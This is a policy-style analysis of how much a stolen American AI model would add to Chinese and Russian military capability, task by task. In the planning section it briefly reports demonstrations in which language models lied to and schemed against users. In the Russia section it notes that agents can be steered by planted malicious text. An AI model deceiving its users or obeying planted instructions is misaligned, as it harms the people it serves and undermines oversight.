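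In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that AI could give hacking a strategic importance it has rarely had. Almost all known cyber operations have had only tactical effects, although governments have long described cyber weapons as strategic. Attackers have struggled to predict what an operation would do, to work within complex secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts has held them back most and expects AI agents to relieve it.

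An example with invented numbers shows how this could make a stolen model valuable. Suppose a hacking service has 100 experts who each work 50 weeks a year. Without AI, an operation takes ten weeks of expert time, so the service can run 500 operations a year. If a Chinese model cuts that time to five weeks, the service can run 1,000, and if a stolen American model cuts it to two weeks, the service can run 2,500. The theft would then add 1,500 operations a year, if the service had enough chips and enough targets worth attacking. It would add far fewer if secrecy rules or doubts about the effects, rather than expert time, limited the number of operations.

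Remler cites a report by Anthropic that a group, probably Chinese, used Anthropic's model to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. This is evidence that the model is useful for hacking, but it doesn't show how much the model added to what the group could have done with others. The hackers accepted the risk that Anthropic would notice and cut them off, which may mean that they thought its model was better, or only that it was convenient.

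With stolen weights, the hackers would have had the same ability without an American company watching. But as Remler points out, a Chinese model that hackers run on their own computers is just as private. The theft would therefore add only the difference in skill between the two models, which is still large for long operations and smaller for finding individual flaws.

Defenders could reduce the gain by using their own AI to repair their software, as with Mythos. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats cyber offence against cyber defence as one of the four. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND researchers think AI could eventually favour the defence by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. A defender has to protect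 everything against an attacker who needs only one flaw, so removing flaws before anyone installs the software helps the defender most. The researchers also say that the AI systems guarding a network can themselves become targets.

Remler, writing about the near future, thought rapid improvement was tilting the balance towards attackers. Both views can be correct, because old software stays in use for years after better tools for writing new software appear.

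### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence services collect more text, images and signals than their staff can analyze, and they have buildings for the servers a model would need. A model that analyzed all this material would clearly be useful, but it is hard to tell how much more useful an American model would be than a Chinese one.

In 2025, the security company Recorded Future studied the PLA's efforts by examining military newspapers, research papers, patents and purchasing records. The most ambitious design came from a research institute of NORINCO, which applied for a patent in October 2024. The institute proposed starting with a military model built on Zhipu's ChatGLM and training it further on published material, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images and maps, and technical data about weapons. The inventors said the result could support every stage of intelligence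 work, from planning what to collect to checking the finished report for accuracy.

Other designs were more modest. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed using small Llama models, with 7 billion weights, to help process satellite data. A centre at the Academy of Military Sciences wanted a model to turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. Much stronger models were free to download by then, so these researchers already had access to better ones.

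One contractor, DataExa, says its military model has more than 70 uses, from command in combat to coordinating swarms of unmanned systems. Recorded Future did not test any of the technical claims made by developers and sellers, and warned that they had reasons to exaggerate. It found only three purchases that were likely for intelligence work, one of them an early-warning system for infectious disease.

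Recorded Future judges that it "remains unclear" how effective the PLA's tools will be. Its report sets out six possible outcomes, ranging from significant improvements to significant failures. Which one occurs depends on how the PLA's experiments turn out, whether the PLA assesses them accurately, and whether it uses AI for suitable tasks. A stolen model might improve the experiments, but it would not help officers who misread the results.

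A group that included members of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in 2024 that existing language models invented facts too often for direct use in open-source intelligence. Two writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, argued that a model can draw only on its training data and can't replace fresh intelligence. A more reliable American model would invent facts less often, which might make some tasks practical for the first time, but it would not supply fresh intelligence.

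A stolen American model might make Chinese intelligence analysis more objective, an advantage that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. Recorded Future warns that analysts who use models trained to follow Communist Party ideology could produce less objective intelligence. CAISI asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and scored how much the answers repeated the party's talking points. By Remler's account, American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 25 percent. DeepSeek's R1 rose from 9.3 percent to 25.7 percent in Chinese after an update.

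An American model might therefore give a Chinese analyst a franker assessment of how Taiwan or Washington would react in a crisis. But some Chinese security academics warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. The PLA could also retrain a Chinese open-weight model to be more candid, if its leaders wanted that.

A language model is the wrong tool for getting some of the intelligence the PLA wants most. Probasco and colleagues noticed many requests for ways to detect American ships and submarines, and to counter American systems in space. Finding a submarine takes good sensors and specialised programs that pick out faint signals. A stolen language model could help engineers write those programs, but it would not replace the programs or the sensors.

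The other side will also try to hide, and even a far better model can't analyse information it doesn't have. ScienceBlog describes the RAND researchers' idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse an enemy's sensors. Combining many sensors' data into one picture belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is quick in every case, and a clever opponent can try to create the difficult cases.

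### Target selection and the reports from Iran

PLA writers are enthusiastic about faster kill chains. PLA Daily published one or two articles a month on the subject in the period Wang and colleagues studied. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote that intelligent combat systems could make "instant kills" possible. The writers want AI to combine information from land, sea, air and other forces, coordinate groups of unmanned systems and move data faster.

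The most striking evidence that a language model can help comes from American use. Remler writes that Anthropic's Claude models reportedly assisted in targeting during the 2026 operations in Iran, and that this enabled strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Annahar's *The rise of algorithmic war*, an opinion article that discusses a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, also says the United States used algorithmic warfare in Iran.

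If the report is accurate, it shows substantial gross value. But it is second-hand, and "assisted" could mean anything from choosing targets to formatting lists that officers had already drawn up. Air forces often prepare target lists long before a war, so planners might have reached a similar number without Claude. The number of targets also does not show how many were the right ones, or whether striking them achieved anything.

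The report doesn't compare Claude with any other model either, so it can't show net uplift. The model that the United States used in Iran must have existed before June 2026, when Remler's report came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download, matches a later American model in general ability, so by that measure the PLA no longer needs to steal the one used in Iran. The Americans may have had a version adapted for military work, which a general score would not reflect. They also had their own satellites, target files and command software, none of which come with a model's weights.

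Speed is a weak reason to expect a large net gain, because the model handles only part of the kill chain. The times in this example are invented.

| Step | No AI | Chinese model | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and send the data | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Analyse the data and propose a target | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Obtain approval | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
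| Missile flight | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 52 minutes | 51 minutes |

The stolen model does the analysis twice as fast as the Chinese one but shortens the whole chain by only a minute. Greater accuracy could matter more, particularly if commanders refuse to fire based on the weaker model's advice.

CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon believes it must have the most capable AI, such as Claude, to stay ahead of its competitors. A test comparing a better and a worse model on the same targeting task would be stronger evidence that model quality matters, but no such test is public.

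### Planning, command and logistics

A model that planned campaigns much better than human staff could be worth more than any of the tools described so far. Campaign planning is also the use with the least evidence, since a headquarters can't fully test such a model in peacetime.

According to Wang and colleagues, PLA writers complain of too little data, inadequate algorithms and decision-makers who know little about AI. They also fear "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the system selects for them. A stolen model could help with the algorithms, but it would not supply data from Chinese exercises, and generals would still have to learn to question its output. It could also make an information cocoon more convincing.

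The RAND researchers' work on future warfare gives another reason for doubt. ScienceBlog reports that they expect armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and AI makes both more capable without removing this difference. Even with a better model, headquarters would still have incomplete reports, especially if an enemy jammed communications.

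Language models also fail in ways unfamiliar to commanders. An article in Foreign Policy (2026) points out that opponents can hack or manipulate them, and that in demonstrations some have lied to their users and schemed against them. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences warned in 2024 of catastrophic consequences if command systems relied on chatbots beyond their limits.

Staff work is a more modest use, and a stolen model would make little difference to it because Chinese models can already summarise and draft. Two executives of Scale AI, which supplies AI services, argued in a report covered by The Washington Times (2026) that military language models had so far mostly benefited "clever junior staffers, summarizing emails or drafting memos". The executives were arguing for teams of AI agents instead, so they had an interest in calling the existing tools limited.

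*Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, lists several uses in logistics: finding the best routes, scheduling staff, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and tracking soldiers' medical readiness. PLA media also mention digitising records and speeding up deliveries to the front. All of this is valuable, and much of it happens at bases with room for computers. But ordinary software has long calculated routes and schedules, so a language model would mainly read messy records and explain the results.

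Chinese models are probably good enough for support work. MP-IDSA cites reports that China has used DeepSeek's models in hospitals and for training soldiers, where mistakes do less harm than in combat. A supply officer who lacks spare trucks and accurate stock records will gain more from those than from a better model.

### Military software and weapons research

Armed forces depend on enormous amounts of software, much of it old. A model that can rewrite a program, connect two databases or adapt code to Huawei's chips would save engineers a lot of time. Programmers can test the code immediately and run a large model in a data centre. A better model would therefore produce better code, as the wide gap between models on harder coding tests suggests.

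A stolen model is especially attractive for secret missile software because Chinese engineers can't safely pay to use American models for it, as they can for ordinary commercial code. Their choice is between a Chinese model and a stolen one. The stolen one might manage large jobs that the Chinese one fails at, and the finished software would stay useful after better Chinese models appeared.

This gain would be large in the best case but often smaller, because a Chinese model three to seven months behind can already do much of the work and engineers can break a big job into pieces. The benchmarks use public or commercial kinds of code, and nobody has published a comparison on the software inside Chinese weapons.

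Weapons design, the Commerce Department's other worry, would gain less directly. Designers of a hypersonic missile or a nuclear warhead depend on physics simulations, test data, and factories that can make the parts. An AI model can help them write simulation code, read the scientific literature and choose which designs to test next. China's weapons laboratories have experienced scientists and strong domestic models for these tasks. A stolen model would probably speed up parts of their work without changing which weapons China can build.

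Biology is harder to judge. Remler reports that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model available by early 2025, scored 38.6 percent on the text questions in a test of practical virology, against an average of 22.6 percent for human experts. Remler thinks this ability alone may not matter to a state with China's scientific talent, though it could in time make more dangerous experiments possible. The most rigorous studies of whether AI helps people develop biological weapons have left out Chinese models, so they can't show how much an American model would add.

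### Drones and other weapons with onboard computers

Remler thinks a large model needs too much energy to run on a weapon's onboard computer, and that consulting a distant model would be too slow for a weapon. Existing AI also performs poorly when sensors are damaged or jammed.

At the typical speeds DeepSeek reports for its V4.1 Flash service, a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second would travel 277 metres before the first token arrived and another kilometre while the model wrote a 138-token answer. A small drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover about 26 metres in that total time, which may be acceptable. For slow drones, the greater problem is that the enemy can jam the radio link.

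American armed forces have the same problem. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* notes that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons or field equipment. A thief with the weights would not face that restriction, but the model would still be too big to run on a drone.

The PLA could use the stolen model to train one small enough to run on battlefield hardware. Remler expects such compressed models, along with better onboard chips, to bring some of the performance of frontier models into combat, and calls the present limits engineering and bureaucratic problems rather than fundamental ones. Chinese developers can already make small models from their own large ones, but training them from a better model would still help somewhat. Researchers at Beihang University, which works closely with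 the PLA, have applied for patents on using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions.

Numbers may matter more than intelligence. ScienceBlog describes the RAND researchers' use of the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War:

Fighting strength = quality of each aircraft × (number of aircraft)²

Suppose one side has 300 fighters that each fight nine times as well as the other side's 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 1 × 950² = 902,500. The drones win because they outnumber the fighters by slightly more than three to one, and three is the square root of nine.

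The same law gives a rough value for smarter drones. If a small model trained with the help of a stolen one made each drone 10 percent more effective, the gain would equal a 4.9 percent increase in numbers, which China could get by building 46 more drones. The law is a simplification that assumes every aircraft can find and shoot at every enemy. A model that let drones keep fighting under jamming that would otherwise disable them could be worth much more, but there is no public evidence that a stolen language model would do that.

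Robotic fighters would also be cheaper than crewed ones. RAND estimates that one similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, so a country could buy about 1,400 of them for the price of 300 J-20s. Whether a country can do that depends on its factories and money, and ScienceBlog reports that the researchers saw the change as a challenge of organisation as much as of technology.

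### Influence operations

Influence operations use false or misleading material to change what people believe. They need fluent text, convincing images and video, and software to manage many accounts. The systems that do this work can run in an ordinary data centre, and Chinese companies are already good at building them. Remler notes that Alibaba has separate systems for audio, images and video, and that ByteDance's video model, Seedance, has attracted wide attention online.

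Chinese operators have already used domestic models in influence campaigns. An Australian security company identified a researcher at Zhipu using an AI system to control thousands of social media accounts aimed at Americans. Leaked documents showed another Chinese company, GoLaxy, using a DeepSeek-powered system to build psychological profiles and run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Remler thinks such operators chose American models mainly because they were free and easy to use, even though open-weight alternatives existed. If so, their choice doesn't show that Chinese models were inadequate, and stealing an American model would add little, because an operator who wanted privacy could already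 switch to a Chinese one.

A better model might argue more persuasively in long private conversations, or write more naturally in languages that Chinese models know less well. But none of these cases shows that writing quality limited the operators. They also need an audience of real people, which a stolen model does not provide, and they have to reach it before the platforms remove their accounts.

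### The tasks compared

No analyst appears to have published an estimate of net uplift for any of these tasks. The PLA's starting point is also uncertain. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because outsiders lack reliable access to information.

The table ranks the tasks roughly by net uplift, assuming the model is stolen in late 2026, soon after its release. An unreleased model would add more, mainly in the first two rows. "Finding" marks a judgment that follows published work by the analysts named. "Inference" marks a conclusion drawn from the evidence on that task without a published estimate to support it.

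| Task | Likely gross value | Likely net uplift to China | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | High (finding: Remler, Sulmeyer) | High for long operations, moderate for finding flaws (inference) | Fairly strong on the gap between models, weak on real operations |
| Military software | High (inference) | Moderate (inference) | Moderate: good coding tests, but none on Chinese military code |
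| Intelligence analysis | High for sorting and summarising (finding: Remler) | Low to moderate (inference) | Weak: patents and purchases, with no measured results |
| Target selection | High (finding: Remler, from reports on Iran) | Low to moderate (inference) | Weak: second-hand reports and no comparison of models |
| Planning and command support | Possibly high (inference) | Unknown, and probably low at first (inference) | Very weak: no public test of either country's models |
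| Weapons research | Moderate (inference) | Low to moderate (inference) | Weak: the Commerce Department's list concerns chips |
| Logistics | Moderate (finding: Wang and colleagues) | Low (inference) | Weak: descriptions of uses, with few results |
| Influence operations | Moderate to high (finding: Remler) | Low (inference) | Moderate: known campaigns with Chinese models, but no comparison of their effects |
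| Drones and other weapons with onboard computers | Low for large models at present (finding: Remler) | Very low directly, low through smaller models (inference) | Moderate on the physical limits, weak on smaller models |

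## Why the estimate differs for Russia

Russia would probably gain less than China from stealing an American model because it has far fewer chips, and most of its gain would come from using the model for hacking. Russia's own AI models are weaker than China's, but this makes little difference to the estimate because Russian forces can also download the best Chinese open-weight models, so they start from almost the same place as China.

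These conclusions are inferences. CSIS, CSET and the US Army have published on Russian AI, but none appears to have estimated how much stolen weights would add to Russian military power.

### Russia's own models

Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, makes YandexGPT. In January 2025, Dubow (2025) put GigaChat MAX at 20 billion weights, roughly as many as GPT-3.5, which was then about two years old. Dubow also noted that Russian models trailed American ones even in Russian. According to CSET's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025), experts blamed the lag on a lack of innovation, a weak private sector and the war in Ukraine.

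A few months later GigaChat 2 Max came sixth on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, behind models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. GigaChat's developers reported the scores themselves, but Clark (2025) found them believable in *Import AI 417*. Clark concluded that if GigaChat is typical of Russian models, Russia will not compete at the frontier.

Sberbank's more recent estimates conflict. Its chief executive, German Gref, told a technology conference in 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would last (Govorit Moskva, 2026). In October the head of its Siberian division said GigaChat was only about a month behind the latest DeepSeek model (Век, *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка*, 2026). Both estimates could be right only if DeepSeek had fallen about five months behind the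 best Chinese models.

Yandex's figures are no more reliable. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) reports that YandexGPT 5.1 Pro matched high-end commercial models on more than 60 percent of Russian-language tasks in internal tests. But in September a Yandex director joined Gref in acknowledging that Russia trails both China and the United States, according to BFM.ru (2026).

No one appears to have independently measured Russian models from 2026. Someone may do so soon, because Sberbank published the weights of its new flagship, GigaChat 4, on November 26. It has 708 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Faisal (2026) notes in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that the model's benchmark scores come from Sberbank itself.

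### Chinese models as Russia's baseline

If Gref is right that Russian models trail Chinese ones by six months, they trail the best released American models by about nine to 13 months, because Chinese models are three to seven months behind the American ones. A Russian unit can cut its lag to three to seven months by downloading a Chinese model.

The radar example shows how this affects net uplift, the gain over the best model a military could use without the theft. The Russian model's score is invented, like the others.

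| Russia's alternative to theft | Accuracy without theft | Accuracy with the stolen model | Net uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| A downloaded Chinese model | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Counting all 20 points as the value of the theft would include ten that Russia can get for nothing.

Russian companies already use Chinese models heavily. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models handled only 54 percent of the tokens on its cloud platform for businesses. Alibaba's Qwen handled 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reported that use of Chinese models on the cloud platform of the telecom company MTS was 11 times as high in those six months as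 in all of 2025. The customers are businesses, so the figures don't directly measure military use, but they do show that Russian engineers can run these models on Russian computers.

Russia's position is slightly worse than China's because the PLA may be able to use Chinese models before their developers publish the weights. The public got the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro just 12 days after paid access began.

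Russia's official preference for domestic technology complicates the comparison. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin insisted that defence and the security services use only domestic AI (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS). If the armed forces obeyed, their alternative to a stolen American model would be GigaChat or YandexGPT, but the same rule would forbid the stolen model. A secret unit willing to break the rule for an American model could just as easily use a Chinese one. Russia's draft AI law of March 2026 also exempts military uses from its requirements on domestic technology, so the rule may turn out to be looser than Putin's statement.

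### What Russian forces are known to use

There is less evidence that Russia's military uses foreign language models than that the PLA does. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also by Bondar, states in its summary that Russian developers adapt Mistral, Qwen and Llama models for military use. Its detailed discussion is more cautious, saying that the military "will likely" draw on the same tools as civilian start-ups and research teams, whose job advertisements show them building on open-weight models. The report does not identify a language model that a Russian combat unit uses.

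Russian military specialists rate their own text-processing AI at 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, or early research. They rate image and sound processing at 6 to 9. Officers could make good use of a better text model, since preparing and approving documents takes more than 55 percent of commanders' time when they plan and run operations. But this is ordinary staff work, and a downloaded Qwen model could do much of it.

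Russian models may have military uses too. Russia.Post's *Frontline AI* says that the armed forces use models from Yandex and Sberbank, but CSIS found no public evidence of formal partnerships between Russia's large technology companies and the Defence Ministry. Both could be true if engineers adapt the models informally or the contracts are secret. *Russian aerospace maker turns to local AI for aircraft design* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a manufacturer now uses GigaChat in early design work, though that is some way from use in combat.

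The command software best known from the war in Ukraine does not seem to depend on a language model, so a better model would not speed up the artillery strikes it is used for. With Glaz/Groza, a drone operator marks a target, and the program works out the target's coordinates and uses stored firing tables to calculate how the artillery should aim. CSIS reports that this cut the time between detecting a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

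Russia has made the most progress with AI in drones, which also use small, specialised programs. The V2U attack drone reportedly finds targets with YOLOv5, an openly available image-recognition network, running on a small Nvidia computer. Versions that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no radio link to jam. With the much cheaper Molniya, the operator locks on to a moving shape that stands out from its background, and the drone then follows it. In June 2025, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, but by April 2026 Bondar reported that every mass-produced version of the Molniya had basic AI as standard.

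A stolen American language model could help Russian engineers write and test this software, but it would be far too large to run on either drone. It also would not supply combat footage to train the drones' image recognition. Russia has been collecting that footage systematically since 2025.

### Chips under sanctions

Russia still gets the small chips that drones need. Bondar examined a Ukrainian database of parts from recovered Russian drones and found 705 that could support AI. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors, and Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the parts. ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) and the US Army's T2COM (2025) put more emphasis on Chinese components. This may be partly because Bondar counted parts by the maker's home country, while many Western parts reach Russia through China.

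Chips for data centres are much scarcer. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia makes no advanced chips, its supercomputers use older Nvidia ones, and sanctions have halted imports of the American chips developers need to train models. Smuggling used to make up for some of the shortage. In 2024 an Indian drug company was among the suppliers of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. But bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* cites a Novaya Gazeta report that grey-market imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

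China has not supplied the AI chips Russia lacks. Its chipmakers serve Chinese customers first, and Gref's talks in China in May 2026 about getting the country's most advanced chips were inconclusive. Russia's own AI chips are due in about 2029 or 2030.

Even so, Russia could run a stolen model on a small scale. Suppose the model is as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro and takes up 1,600 gigabytes. A typical older Nvidia server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in all, so one copy needs three servers. If "dozens" of imported servers means 60, and "thousands" means 2,000, the numbers are:

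| Servers | Copies of the model | Agents, at 50 per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 60, a year's imports at the 2026 rate | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2,000, a year's imports at the 2024 rate | 666 | 33,300 |

Under the same assumption about agents, 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 output would give China about 47,000 agents. Most of Russia's imported servers also belong to companies that already use them, though the state could take them over. A thousand agents would be plenty for a specialised hacking unit but far too few for a whole army's staff.

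Cheaper hardware would not help much. Nvidia's A4000 was the most widely used graphics card among Russian companies in one survey, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. Each card has 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 100 of them just to hold the model.

Russia has one technical advantage over China, because Russian engineers with Nvidia servers could avoid some of the work of adapting a stolen model to Huawei's chips.

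Russia could also ease the shortage by using data centres abroad. After Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, Putin signed a decree that lets companies use foreign data centres with the security services' permission. Kazakhstan is a possible location, since one of its banks has announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips. As with China's rented computing, the state would benefit mainly because companies that moved work abroad would free up chips at home.

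The chip shortage would matter most if Russia wanted to use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, as China might. Gref said that success in AI now goes to whoever can run many experiments at once, which takes a great deal of computing power. A stolen model could help Russian researchers design those experiments, but they would still lack the chips to run them.

### Where a stolen model would still matter

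Hacking is the strongest case for a large Russian gain, because it requires relatively few chips and Russia already has experienced hackers. The US government has blamed Russian military intelligence for the 2017 NotPetya attack, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020.

The model would probably benefit Russia mainly by letting it run more operations, rather than by improving each one. A skilled team already knows how to do much of what the model can do, so the model adds less to any single operation than it would for beginners. But skilled people can choose worthwhile targets, notice the model's mistakes and supervise many operations at once. If each operation needed 20 agents, the 1,000 agents in the table could work on 50 operations at the same time.

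Russian hackers can get most of that benefit without theft, because they can download GLM-5.3 just as Chinese hackers can. The stolen model would mainly add a better ability to complete long operations without help.

A stolen American model might also be harder to trick than a Chinese one. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. A defender could exploit this by planting misleading text where a hacking agent would read it. The figure comes from older models, though, and newer Chinese ones may resist better.

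It would also be less of a problem for Russia than for China if open models soon caught up with a stolen one. If the stolen model stays ahead for four months, the PLA may not be fighting a war during that time. Russia has been fighting in Ukraine since 2022 and could use the model against Ukrainian networks immediately. Four months of better access to Ukrainian communications could matter in the war, even if an equally good Chinese model came out a month later.

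The estimate would change most if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models. China's armed forces could still use the new models, but Russia's would be left with old Chinese ones, other countries' open models and GigaChat. A stolen American model would then help Russia more than China on each task, unless China shared its new models with Russia. Chinese and Russian officials discussed military uses of AI in February 2024, but Bondar describes the partnership as unequal and expects China's strategic interests to limit it.
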